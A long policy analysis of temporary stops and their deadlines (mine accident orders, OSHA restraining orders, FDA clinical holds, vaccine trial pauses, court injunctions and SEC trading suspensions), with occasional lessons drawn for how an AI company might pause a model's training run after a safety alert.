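The closure of the area was close to a model provisional stop. One secondhand report started it, a quick test followed, and a clean result ended it. The hold on the compressor shows what can happen without a review deadline. MSHA kept it idle for more than five weeks because the agency could not rule out the compressor, even as the evidence against it got weaker. In the agency's defence, holding one machine costs far less than closing part of a mine, so it takes less evidence to justify.

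The inspector might have avoided both stops with a phone call. Hours before the doctor's warning, the hospital had measured the carbon monoxide level in the miner's blood at 4.8 percent. A toxicologist later testified that symptoms of poisoning appear above 15 percent. Nobody from MSHA interviewed the doctor before or after closing the area.

### Reviews that came too late

A judge upheld the M-Class order in January 2019, based on what MSHA knew at the time it was issued. The FMSHRC overturned that ruling by three votes to two. The majority thought an inspector could close an area on a good-faith belief that an accident had happened, but that the order could not stand if none had, and that MSHA should then cancel it quickly. That is nearly a two-tier rule, with belief as the trigger standard and an actual accident as the sustaining standard.

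In June 2021, the appeals court threw out both the order and the commission's decision. It held that there was nothing left to decide because MSHA had ended the order three years earlier. The court accepted that the order had been in force too briefly for anyone to litigate it fully, but thought the same dispute was unlikely to recur.

Reviews can be much faster. In 1993, an inspector issued an accident order at a Pennsylvania mine on 5 March. The company's challenge arrived on 12 March, and the judge held a hearing on 18 March and upheld the order on 24 March. Barbour (1993), in *FMSHRC ALJ decision Docket PENN 93-221-R*, noted that this speed had required the lawyers' complete cooperation. M-Class had also asked for a fast hearing, but the judge in its case refused. In both cases, the company had to start the review. With a review deadline, MSHA would have had to justify the hold on the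 compressor by a set date, whether or not M-Class sued.

Some accident orders last much longer. After a mine disaster in April 2010, MSHA changed its order at Performance Coal's mine more than 60 times, and the order was still in force when the company's case reached the appeals court. The court decided that operators may ask for temporary relief from changes to an accident order, according to Justia's summary of *Performance Coal Co. v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission* (2011). Operators cannot ask for temporary relief from an imminent-danger order. In a dispute over a roof fall at a Pattison Sand mine, another appeals court agreed that an accident had occurred but held that the commission could modify the order, according to an FMSHRC case summary.

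Operators complain that MSHA uses the power too freely. Equipment World's *MSHA's expansive use of Section 103(k) orders* describes indefinite shutdowns of entire mines, sometimes with no discernible event. M-Class's history gives this complaint only limited support. The company received 14 other accident orders in 2018 and 10 in 2019, and Henderson observed that the company had not identified any in which it disputed the accident. However, a company has little reason to contest an order that will end before the hearing.

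### Five days without notice

An OSHA inspector who found the same danger in a factory could not close the factory. Under section 13, the inspector must warn the workers and the employer, and tell them that he or she is recommending court action. The Secretary of Labor then decides whether to ask a federal court for an order. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses, a worker who may be injured as a result can sue to make the Secretary ask. An employer who doesn't fix the problem after the warning can keep working until the court acts.

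If the court issues a temporary restraining order without notice to the employer, the order lasts no more than five days. To stop the work for longer, the government has to return to court with the employer present. As with restraining orders in general, the court can make the first decision after hearing only one side, but it hears both before making the next.

Section 13 comes closer to a two-tier stop than anything in the Mine Act. It sets a short first period with a deadline, after which work can resume if the government does nothing. But it does not require a greater danger for the longer order. The evidence has to be stronger only in that it must now withstand the employer's reply.

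The court can also exempt some people from the order, including those needed to remove the danger and those needed to keep a continuous process ready to resume, such as a furnace that is slow to restart. These exemptions reduce the disruption without leaving the hazard in place, and they let the repair begin on the first of the five days.

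## Clinical holds and paused drug trials

A clinical hold is an order by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to delay or suspend a drug trial. The rule governing holds sets several deadlines, but none of them ends a hold. The FDA can stop a trial because too little is known about a drug's risks, and the trial stays stopped until its sponsor satisfies the agency, which often takes months. Reviews can go much faster. In 2020, AstraZeneca restarted its COVID-19 vaccine trial in Britain after six days, while the American part stayed paused for nearly seven weeks.

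### How a hold starts and ends

Before testing a new drug on people, a trial's *sponsor* (the company or researcher responsible for it) must send FDA an investigational new drug application. The trial can begin 30 days later unless FDA imposes a hold under section 312.42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). FDA can also impose a hold on a trial that is already running.

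A complete hold stops every trial under the application. A partial hold stops only some of them, or only part of one, such as the group on the highest dose. While a trial is on hold, the sponsor may not give the drug to new participants. Participants already taking it should stop unless FDA decides that continuing would be safer for them.

In a Phase 1 trial, usually a drug's first test in people, FDA can impose a hold if participants face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury" or if the application contains too little information to assess the risk. Other grounds include unqualified investigators and a misleading brochure for the doctors involved. In the later Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, which test whether the drug works, FDA can also impose a hold if the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives".

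The FDA's current summary, *IND Application Procedures*, gives examples of problems that can lead to a clinical hold. A drug may contain impurities that nobody has defined well enough to judge their danger, or the animal studies may not support the planned dose. A sponsor may also plan to dose everyone at once with a drug that could cause a sudden reaction, instead of treating one person first and waiting.

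FDA must try to resolve the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can impose the hold by telephone, with a brief reason, and send a full written explanation later. The sponsor has to answer every issue in that explanation.

| Step | Deadline | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews a new application | 30 days after receipt | The trial can begin |
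| FDA explains a hold in writing | 30 days after imposing it | The hold continues |
| The sponsor answers | None | The hold continues; after a year, FDA may make the application inactive |
| FDA rules on a complete answer | 30 days after receipt | The hold continues |

A sponsor can therefore begin a new trial if FDA does not respond, but cannot restart a stopped one that way. FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), the manual for the agency's drugs center, tells staff who miss the last deadline to contact the sponsor and discuss their progress, but the sponsor has to keep waiting.

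The last clock doesn't start until the sponsor has addressed everything. If an answer leaves something out, the drugs center tells the sponsor within 14 days. The biologics center, which handles vaccines and gene therapies, has 30 days to do so, according to FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2026). Even a complete answer may reveal new problems, and FDA can continue the hold because of them.

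Inactive status mostly serves to keep FDA's records in order and does not determine whether the drug is dangerous. Before applying it, FDA must let the sponsor argue for keeping the application active. If the application stays inactive for five years, FDA can propose to terminate it.

### Who has to prove what

The threshold for a hold over missing information is very low. FDA doesn't need evidence that the drug is harmful, only a gap in the application large enough to prevent a judgment. This resembles the "cannot rule it out" standard in OpenAI's rule for security alerts, except that FDA can act without a prior alert.

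FDA must meet a higher standard to pause a trial for bad design. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, its 1987 explanation of the rule, the agency wrote that it had intentionally placed "a substantial burden" on itself by using the word "clearly". It wanted to avoid interrupting expensive research over trivial or easily corrected flaws. It chose not to judge the design of Phase 1 trials except for safety, and accepted that a few poorly designed ones would go ahead.

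Once a hold is in force, the burden of proof is on the sponsor, who must correct the problems or otherwise satisfy FDA that the trial can proceed. FDA does not have to meet a higher standard to keep the hold in place, so a hold is not a two-tier stop. This makes some sense because the sponsor has the drug and the data, and can run the missing tests. Also, a delay before the first dose costs mainly money, although that is less true if the people waiting have a fatal disease and no other treatment.

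A gene therapy trial for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, shows how long the sponsor's task can take. A study in primates had found damage in clusters of nerve cells near the spinal cord, although the animals had no apparent symptoms. The FDA imposed a partial hold when only four of the 24 planned patients had joined the high-dose group. Researchers searched the patients' records and found no sign of the same damage.

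The FDA lifted the hold on 30 July 2021, after longer animal studies had found changes that did not get worse. By then the trial had ended without filling its high-dose group. Its last patient had finished in May, according to *Intrathecal Onasemnogene Abeparvovec for Sitting, Nonambulatory Patients with Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, and the sponsor had decided that the study had met its objectives.

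FDA also has a more drastic power, termination, which ends all trials under an application. For Phase 1 trials, the first ground for termination is almost word for word the same as the ground for a hold, but FDA must usually propose the termination and let the sponsor respond. To terminate at once, it must find an immediate and substantial danger to people's health. FDA can leave a trial on hold without having to move to termination, so the two powers only loosely resemble a two-tier rule.

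Since September 2023, the biologics center has also had a policy that lets its staff impose a hold without the usual discussion if a sponsor has already voluntarily stopped a trial for safety reasons and is investigating. The sponsor then needs permission to restart the trial. This keeps companies from restarting too soon, but it may also make them slower to stop.

### Why holds don't wait for appeals

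When FDA was writing the 1987 rule, some commenters wanted more protection for sponsors. One asked for 48 hours' notice before a safety hold and longer notice before any other hold. Another accepted that safety holds might have to start immediately but wanted every other hold to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, including a formal hearing.

FDA refused both requests. Its reviewers had only 30 days before a new trial could begin, and a sponsor could then make significant changes to the trial without telling the agency in advance. FDA believed a process this fast needed informal and flexible procedures. The agency also declined to set a fixed notice period, because the right length would depend on how imminent the danger was and who was available to discuss it.

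The argument is convincing for a new trial, because if a hold had to wait for an appeal, participants could be taking the drug long before anyone decided whether they should. But it only explains why a hold should take effect immediately. It doesn't rule out a deadline by which FDA must justify continuing the hold. FDA instead gave itself more time to explain a hold in writing, extending the proposed 15 days to 30 because it doubted that 15 would be enough.

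A sponsor can ask FDA to reconsider a hold, and sponsors occasionally sue. Regenxbio, a gene therapy company, sued in November 2019 over holds on an eye treatment, claiming that FDA had given no reasoned explanation. FDA lifted the hold in January 2020, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023).

### How common holds are and how long they last

FDA's drugs center received 1,410 new applications in fiscal year 2013 and put 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold in the first 30 days. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason, ahead of clinical concerns and animal toxicology. More than half of the held applications became active within a year. Applications fared about the same whether they were for rare or common diseases, and whether they came from companies or academic researchers.

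Manufacturing problems have continued to lead to holds. In a study of safety problems with drug quality, Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues at FDA identified 147 commercial and 211 research applications that the drugs center put on hold between June 2016 and June 2021. Many holds, then, have little to do with a patient falling ill. They resemble hold points on a building site, where work waits until someone has checked the materials.

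Later counts show more holds but disagree on the number. Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023) cites a Wall Street Journal review that found an average of 664 holds a year from 2017 to 2021, up from 557 in the previous five years, and 747 in 2022 by mid-December. Pink Sheet counted 380 holds at the drugs center in fiscal year 2022, 121 of them partial, and 115 at the biologics center in calendar year 2022. These total only 495, so the two reviews probably counted different things.

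The trend also depends on the type of product. Holds at the drugs center rose by 62 percent between 2018 and 2022, while holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 to 70. These totals can't be compared with the 8.9 percent rate for 2013, because they can include trials that were already running. For scale, FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts* lists 1,960 new applications in 2025.

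Data on how long clinical holds last come mostly from companies that had to tell their shareholders about them. Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development*, found 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs from 2016 to 2021. The 29 holds over toxicity lasted a median of 74 days, and the seven over manufacturing lasted a median of 108. CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) reports an average of 6.2 months for a wider list of 94 disclosed holds from January 2020 to January 2024. A few very long holds can raise an average, which may explain part of the gap. Private companies and universities rarely appear in either list.

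So even if FDA always met its 30-day deadline, most of a typical hold would fall outside those 30 days. The sponsor spends much of that time gathering data, and a new animal study or manufacturing change can't be finished in a few weeks.

Holds are also expensive. Snyder and colleagues estimated that a toxicity hold cut the market value of a small or medium-sized biotech company by a median of 15 percent, but had no median effect on large companies. Some of that loss could reflect bad news about the drug, which investors would have learned anyway.

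### The effect of a 30-day deadline

Cohen and colleagues' study of drug approvals, described earlier, suggested that deadlines push regulators to approve too easily. The 30-day review may have the opposite effect, because a hold is the simplest way to get more time. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that the agency often sends questions at the very end of the period and that some trials never come off hold, even after several rounds of questions. Peter Marks, then head of the biologics center, blamed the high number of gene therapy holds partly on inexperienced sponsors and incomplete applications, but acknowledged that his staff's workload was also a factor.

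If reviewers use holds this way, a drafter who shortens a review deadline may get more stops rather than faster decisions. The remedy is to raise problems earlier. The biologics center now aims to ask for missing information by day 21 when it has the staff. *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular and gene therapy INDs* (Tull, Boehmer and colleagues) examines a pilot program from 2023 and 2024 that reduced gene therapy holds, according to Inside Health Policy (2025). The team consisted of current and former FDA officials, so the agency was largely assessing its own work.

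The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026) describes a roundtable at which participants said that companies send FDA far more data than it requires because they fear a hold. A trial can legally begin if FDA has not responded after 30 days, but participants said that sponsors and investors distrust this silence, and that some hospitals refuse to start without written confirmation.

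The participants wanted FDA to explain in writing, with every hold, how it could be resolved. They also proposed a milder name, "notice of additional information requested", for cases when nobody has yet received the drug. The biotechnology industry's trade association paid for the meeting, which is a reason to be wary of its complaints about cost. Still, the new name would not change FDA's powers, and it would distinguish an incomplete file from a patient's death. Investors now see both under the same label.

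### Stopping rules written in advance

Most holds start with a judgment by FDA staff. Researchers can also commit in advance to stopping a trial if certain results appear, and many large trials have an independent *data monitoring committee* to watch for those results. Its members, usually doctors and statisticians, can compare the treatment groups while everyone else remains "blinded", meaning unaware of who is receiving which treatment.

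The committee needs strict rules because it looks at the results more than once. If it tested for a difference five times at the usual 5 percent level, it would have about a 14 percent chance of finding one where none existed. A *stopping boundary* corrects for this by setting the strength of evidence needed at each look. Under the common O'Brien–Fleming boundary, the committee can stop the trial at the first of five looks only if a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about five times in a million. At the last look, the threshold is about 4 percent.

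This is the reverse of a two-tier stop, since the boundary requires the most evidence at the beginning. Crossing it normally ends the trial for good, and a trial that ends too early may never answer its question. Committees often require weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, and they can recommend a temporary stop even if the trial has not crossed a boundary. In July 2014, the organization running a French trial of treatments for septic shock suspended it after the committee asked for a careful examination of serious adverse events. The trial later restarted and recruited its last patient in June 2015. *Design and conduct of the activated protein C and corticosteroids* reports that the researchers stayed blinded throughout.

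Rules for temporary stops can be much simpler. *Rapid intravenous symptom-inhibiting fentanyl induction (SIFI)* describes a small trial for people who use unregulated fentanyl. Its investigators will stop enrollment if drug-related problems requiring intervention occur in 5 of the first 10 participants, 10 of the first 20, 15 of the first 30 or 20 of the first 40. They must then revise the plan and get an ethics board's approval before resuming. The trial has no independent committee, so the investigators, who want the trial to succeed, apply the rule themselves.

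The limit is always half the participants, but half of 10 is much weaker evidence than half of 40. If the true rate of these problems is 30 percent, the first 10 participants would still reach the limit about 15 percent of the time, and the first 40 less than 1 percent of the time. So the investigators will stop on weak evidence early, when they know least about the treatment, and will need stronger evidence later.

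### The AstraZeneca trial, September 2020

On 8 September 2020, AstraZeneca said it had paused a late-stage trial of its COVID-19 vaccine because of an unexplained illness in Britain, BioWorld reported. The company had stopped injections in its trials worldwide two days earlier, after a British participant developed neurological symptoms. Doctors suspected transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. About 18,000 people worldwide had received injections in the trials, some of them a comparison product instead of the vaccine. With that many participants, somebody was likely to fall seriously ill by coincidence.

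An earlier pause, in July, had ended after doctors diagnosed the affected participant with multiple sclerosis, which they considered unrelated to the vaccine. In the September case, the vaccine was harder to rule out as the cause. An independent committee reviewed the case and advised the British regulator that the trial could safely resume, and injections restarted in Britain on 12 September. The American part stayed on hold until 23 October, when the FDA finished reviewing safety data from all the trials.

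| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Injections stopped | 6 September | 6 September |
| Injections allowed again | 12 September | 23 October |
| Length | 6 days | 47 days |

The pause did not establish whether the vaccine had caused the illness. The University of Oxford, which developed the vaccine, told participants that reviewers had considered the illnesses in its trials either unlikely to be connected to the vaccine or impossible to classify on the available evidence. When the researchers published their first results that December, they still considered a link possible in one case. Britain had therefore restarted the trial without ruling out the hazard. A standard that required proof of harm to continue the pause would also have let the trial restart, while one that required proof of safety could have kept it stopped for years.

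It's hard to tell whether the FDA's additional 41 days made anyone safer. The agency was reviewing a foreign case for an American trial that had barely begun, so it may have had more to learn than its British counterpart, and its pause interrupted less work. But the trial resumed in both countries, and the long pause delayed American data on a vaccine that other countries were already preparing to use.

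The best evidence on public confidence in this vaccine is the brief rise in hesitancy after the European suspensions of 2021, described earlier. It doesn't apply directly to the trial pause in September 2020, because no member of the public was waiting for an appointment then, and people could have taken the pause as a sign that the safety checks were working.

The FDA still stops large trials over a single case. In February 2025, according to BioWorld, Moderna disclosed a hold on its late-stage norovirus vaccine trial after one report of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. One case is weak evidence of cause, but a trial with thousands of participants can expose many more people to a possible harm in a week than an early trial does in a year.

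### The Johnson & Johnson pause, April 2021

On 13 April 2021, FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, which was already in use. They knew of six vaccinated women, aged 18 to 48, who had developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. One had died. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, so the known rate was below one case per million doses.

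The agencies had other reasons to take the six cases seriously. The combination of clots and low platelets was very unusual, and European regulators had just linked a similar condition to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses related technology. Doctors also needed a warning, because heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make these patients worse. In their announcement, the agencies told doctors what to look for and asked them to report any cases.

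By 23 April, the agencies had confirmed 15 cases among nearly 8 million doses, all in women, three of whom had died. The rate was about 7 per million doses for women under 50 and about 1 per million for older women. The agencies ended the pause that evening, even though the evidence that the vaccine was causing clots had become stronger in those ten days.

They did so because they weighed the clots against the deaths and hospital stays the vaccine would prevent, and the benefits were much larger. They added a warning about the risk to younger women. If the rule had been to continue the pause as long as the vaccine was probably causing clots, the same evidence would have kept vaccinations stopped. A sustaining standard for a useful product has to compare the harm the product causes with the harm of going without it, as in the earlier threshold calculation.

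The pause did not visibly damage Americans' general willingness to be vaccinated, according to the hesitancy figures given earlier. But people may have lost trust in Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, since they could avoid it and still accept another COVID-19 vaccine.

In May 2022, after 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, FDA limited the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different one. The known rate of these clots had risen from about 2 cases per million doses in April 2021 to about 3, and by then most Americans could easily get a vaccine that didn't cause them.

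## Restraining orders and ten-day trading suspensions

American judges can order people to stop what they are doing before hearing from them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, can suspend trading in a company's shares in much the same way. Unlike clinical holds, these stops expire. A judge's order lasts up to 14 days, or 28 with an extension, and an SEC suspension lasts up to ten business days. For decades, the SEC got around its limit by issuing one suspension after another, until the Supreme Court ruled against the practice in 1978.

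### Three steps in court

An *injunction* is a court order to do something or, more often, to refrain from doing something. Suppose a farmer learns on a Friday that an out-of-state quarry company will start blasting next door on Monday. A geologist warns her that the blasts could permanently drain the spring that waters her animals.

She first asks a federal judge for a *temporary restraining order*. Under Rule 65 in the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2010), the judge can issue one without notifying the company only if sworn facts "clearly show" that she will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the company can respond. Her lawyer must also certify any attempts to notify the company and explain why the judge should not require notice. According to the committee notes printed with the rule, a phone call is better than no notice. But a warning would sometimes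 defeat the order's purpose, for example by giving a seller of pirated goods time to hide them.

The order expires within 14 days. The judge can extend it once for the same length, for good cause, and must record the reasons. Any longer extension needs the company's consent. With two days' notice, the company can ask the judge to lift the order early.

To keep the quarry closed until the lawsuit ends, the farmer needs a *preliminary injunction*. The judge must notify the company and hold a hearing as early as possible. If the farmer doesn't pursue her request at the hearing, the judge must lift the restraining order. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), she must show that she is likely to win the lawsuit, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that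 the injunction is in the public interest.

If she wins the lawsuit, she can ask for a *permanent injunction*. She must again show irreparable harm, a balance of hardships in her favour and consistency with the public interest. She must also show that other legal remedies, such as money, would be inadequate. *Supreme Court Reasserts Standard for Injunctive Relief in NEPA Cases* (2010) reports that the Court confirmed this test for environmental cases in a dispute involving Monsanto.

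| | Restraining order without notice | Preliminary injunction | Permanent injunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Sworn facts clearly showing immediate, irreparable harm | Likely success and likely irreparable harm, with hardships and the public interest in the applicant's favour | Actual success, irreparable harm and no adequate legal remedy, with the same two considerations |
| Hearing | None before the order | Both sides | Usually a full trial |
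| Length | 14 days, extendable once | Usually until judgment | Set by the court, often with no end date |
| Appeal | Usually unavailable | Available immediately | Available after judgment |

This procedure fits the two-tier pattern better than any stop described so far. The first period is short, the order lapses by default, and the burden of proof stays on the farmer. However, "clearly show" is not a low standard. Her evidence is weak at first mainly because nobody has challenged it. At the hearing, the quarry company can question her geologist and bring its own.

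The second step can be hard for people worried about a hazard that nobody has studied. In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to stop the US Navy from using a type of sonar in training off southern California, arguing that it should first have prepared an environmental impact statement. The Navy replied, according to the US Supreme Court's summary, that it had trained there for 40 years without a documented sonar injury to a marine mammal. The appeals court had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court called that standard too lenient and required the harm to be likely. The groups therefore needed strong evidence of harm before the Navy had done the study that might have provided it.

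Brown and Fazio point out that the Court did not address the "sliding scale" test, under which a strong showing on one part can make up for a weaker showing on another. This test is closer to the earlier threshold calculation, in which a severe enough loss can justify a stop even if its probability is low.

### Paying for a wrongful stop

The farmer may also have to post *security*, a sum the judge sets to cover the quarry company's costs and damages if the court later finds that it was wrongfully stopped. Suppose closing the quarry costs $5,000 a day, and the judge sets the security at $70,000 for 14 days. If the order proves wrongful, the company can claim that money without starting a new lawsuit.

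Security gives the farmer a reason to consider the company's losses. Suppose that losing the spring would cost her $500,000 and that the order would prevent it. She would want a free order however unlikely the danger was. If she forfeits $70,000 whenever the danger turns out not to be real, the order is worthwhile for her only if the probability of danger is above about 12 percent. That is close to the 14 percent that the earlier formula gives when it compares the company's loss with hers.

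Security works less well when the danger threatens many people. An environmental group or a worried employee would risk their own money to protect others, and might decide to say nothing. A rival would willingly post security if it gained more from the delay than it could forfeit. Rule 65 also exempts the federal government from posting security, so a company that the government wrongly stops has no security from which to recover its losses.

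### Ten business days without trading

The SEC can suspend trading in almost any stock, without a hearing or a judge's approval, if it believes the public interest and the protection of investors require it. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* lists reasons it might do so, such as out-of-date information about a company, questions about the accuracy of its press releases, and possible manipulation of its share price. In a *pump-and-dump* scheme, for instance, promoters drive up the price with misleading recommendations and then sell their own shares.

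The SEC does not warn a company before suspending trading in its stock, because a warning could undermine the investigation and could hurt the company even if the SEC decided against a suspension. It acknowledges that suspensions often cause a dramatic fall in the share price, so some of the damage can remain after trading resumes.

When a ten-day suspension ends, whether trading resumes by default depends on where the stock trades. On an exchange, trading can resume immediately. In the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade without an exchange, dealers cannot resume quoting prices until someone has reviewed current information about the company. Usually a broker does this and files a form with FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, so the company has to find a broker willing to vouch for its information. In the meantime, investors can still place some trades on their own initiative.

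The Code of Federal Regulations' *Summary suspensions pursuant to Exchange Act Section 12(k)(1)(A)* allows anyone harmed by a suspension to file a sworn petition asking the SEC to end the suspension it imposed. When the SEC refused to end a COVID-19-era suspension, Commissioner Hester Peirce wrote that suspended companies can go straight to a federal appeals court, according to Law360's *SEC's Peirce Says Trade Suspension Appeals Belong In Court*.

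### SEC v. Sloan

The U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) describes how the SEC once used repeated renewals to extend trading suspensions far beyond the ten-day limit. On 29 November 1973, the SEC suspended trading in the shares of Canadian Javelin, apparently because of allegedly misleading press releases. It kept renewing the suspension until 26 January 1975. It then issued 37 consecutive orders that stopped trading from 29 April 1975 to 2 May 1976, because Canadian police were investigating alleged manipulation of the stock.

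Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares and had traded heavily in the stock, challenged the suspensions in a federal appeals court. In October 1975, the court dismissed most of his claims as frivolous but took the chaining of orders seriously. According to the later appeals opinion in *Sloan v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, no court had apparently considered the question before, although the SEC traced the practice back to 1944. The judges lacked a record of the second series, so they left Sloan to seek a hearing that the SEC had offered. He asked for it immediately but still hadn't received it when he sued again on 23 April 1976, nine days before the last suspension ended.

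Sloan won in the appeals court and then argued his own case before the Supreme Court. Trading had resumed two years earlier, so the justices first had to decide whether there was still a dispute to settle. They ruled that there was, because suspensions ended too quickly for courts to review them and Canadian Javelin would probably face more. The operator in the M-Class mine case, described earlier, did not get a ruling because the court thought its dispute was unlikely to recur.

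All nine justices agreed that the SEC had exceeded its power. The majority read the law's phrase "for a period not exceeding ten days" as the longest the SEC could suspend trading over any single set of circumstances. It called the power to suspend trading "an awesome power with a potentially devastating impact" on a company and its investors, and expected Congress to say clearly if it wanted the agency to be able to use it indefinitely. Other parts of the law required the SEC to give notice and a chance to be heard before imposing longer restrictions.

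The SEC argued that the law let it renew a suspension whenever it decided, after ten days, that investors still needed protection. It reasoned that if it could suspend a stock again 30 days later because of a second scheme, it could also do so on day ten, and that nothing in the law limited it to new schemes. The Court replied that a power to respond to a new threat does not imply a power to keep responding to the old one.

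The SEC also claimed that its other remedies were inadequate. It said that injunctions took time and evidence and applied only to wrongdoers, whereas it sometimes wanted to stop trading just until investors had the facts. The Court answered that Congress had considered ten days long enough to gather evidence, and that on day ten the SEC could publish its reasons and let investors judge. The SEC had sought an injunction against Canadian Javelin when it began the first series of suspensions.

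Finally, the SEC relied on its long practice and on a 1963 report in which a Senate committee accepted that practice. The Court held that an agency cannot gain a power by repeatedly exceeding its authority. And in 1975 another Senate committee had said it expected the SEC to use a procedure with a hearing for longer suspensions.

At the oral argument, the SEC's lawyer suggested that courts could consider how circumstances changed over a series of suspensions. A justice asked about a court that had approved the second order and then faced 18 more, according to a transcript published by the Supreme Court. If the facts hadn't changed, that court would find it hard to explain why the twentieth order was unlawful when the second was not. The Supreme Court's eventual rule avoids this problem by stopping the series after the first order.

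### After day ten

The majority saw a suspension as an emergency measure that gives the SEC time to prepare other action. After ten days, the agency can ask a court for a restraining order or an injunction. It can also stop trading by suspending a stock's registration for up to 12 months, or revoking it, after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

These remedies are slower, but they give the other side more chances to object. In October 2026, for example, an appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction and asset freeze that the SEC had won against Reven Holdings, a biotech company whose principals allegedly hid millions in pay from investors (InvestmentNews, *Courts backs SEC freeze on biotech firm over investor deception claims*, 2026).

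The Court assumed, without deciding, that the SEC could also suspend the same stock again if it discovered an unrelated scheme.

### What counts as new

If an agency can renew a ten-day order on the same facts as often as it likes, the deadline only determines how often it has to sign a new order. The SEC reconsidered the Canadian Javelin suspension every ten days and kept deciding it was necessary. A drafter can prevent renewals on the same facts by requiring something new each time, but must then define what counts as new.

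The SEC told the Supreme Court that it had three separate reasons for the second series: the alleged manipulation, a change in the company's management, and the company's failure to file current reports. The Court doubted that the change in management was independent of the alleged manipulation. It added that even three independent reasons would leave 34 of the 37 orders without a separate reason. Similarly, a company's safety team might find another odd log entry every week, but if the same faulty tool produced them all, the new entries would not be new reasons to suspect the model.

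Nobody can check whether a reason is new unless the agency states it. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the outcome in a separate opinion, found that the SEC's public notices nearly always repeated one stock sentence about the public interest. When the agency finally offered Sloan a hearing, it wanted him to explain under oath why its undisclosed conclusions were wrong. Brennan noted that one suspension had lasted 13 years, and he feared that the ruling would have no force unless the SEC had to give reasons for each order.

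A deadline can be effective even if extending it doesn't require new facts. A judge can extend a restraining order on the original evidence if there is good cause, but only once without the other side's consent. The judge also has less reason to prolong the order than the person who asked for it. So the lesson of *Sloan* applies mainly when a body can renew its own order any number of times.

### When the danger outlasts the clock

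One objection to a ten-day limit is that a danger may last longer. Justice Blackmun, who also wrote separately, thought Congress had left the SEC some room to issue successive suspensions in an emergency, such as when it could not adequately warn the public of a suspected manipulation in time. Suspending a stock's registration would not help if the wrongdoer was someone other than the company, or if the stock was not registered. It would also leave a gap before the hearing.

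The majority replied, in part, that Congress, not the SEC, should decide whether ten days was too short. But a fixed limit can still expire while a real hazard remains, no matter who sets it. In the opening example, the AI company's stop could run out before its test was finished. If only a second suspicious connection could justify a renewal, the run would then resume with the first one still unexplained.

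A single extension for good cause would solve this problem. The safety team would have to explain why the test was late and when it would finish, but would not need new evidence of danger. A drafter could also count a test result as new evidence even if it concerns the original incident. *Sloan* is stricter, because better evidence of the same scheme does not entitle the SEC to another suspension, and the agency has to take that evidence to a court or a hearing. This is reasonable if the next procedure can start promptly, but a company with no next procedure would have to resume work just as its evidence was getting stronger. The renewal rule in the FRONTIER Act, the AI legislation described in a later section, has the same problem.

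If the evidence never improves, no renewal rule can help, and someone eventually has to accept the risk of resuming or let the stop continue on suspicion alone. The Supreme Court suggested publishing the facts, which makes that choice easier in the stock market because an investor who reads the warning can refuse to buy. Publication does much less to protect people who could be harmed by an AI model that someone else is training.

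### Recent suspensions

The SEC suspended trading in the stocks of 14 foreign companies listed on American exchanges between September 2025 and early February 2026, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Latest SEC Trading Suspensions Should Be a Wake-Up Call for Foreign Issuers* (2026). In each case, the SEC cited potential manipulation by unknown people on social media. TechCreate's shares had risen from $8 to more than $300 in two days. The SEC suspended at least two more stocks, Happy City Holdings and TJGC Group, in June and October 2026.

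These cases show a weakness in the majority's answer to the SEC. An injunction binds particular people and those working with them, but the agency did not know who was promoting these stocks. So it could stop all trading in them for ten business days, but would then have no one to take to court.

Most of the stocks did not resume trading when their suspensions ended. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026) found that the exchanges had followed nearly every suspension with an open-ended halt of their own. Pitanium, a Hong Kong cosmetics company suspended in October, said in February that it had given Nasdaq all the information requested so far. The SEC complied with *Sloan* because it did not issue successive orders, but shareholders still couldn't trade for months.

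In June 2026, the SEC approved a Nasdaq rule that provides a more formal next step. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC* (2026) explains that Nasdaq can now delist a stock after a suspension if its trading suggests manipulation and Nasdaq decides that investors need the protection. It can do so even if it cannot tell whether the company was involved. One critic warned that a ten-day suspension could now lead to "effectively indefinite removal" from the exchange, and others worried that competitors could manipulate a stock to get it suspended. Nasdaq replied that suspensions were too rare for a competitor to predict and that delisting would not be automatic. The company receives written reasons and can postpone the delisting by appealing to an independent panel.

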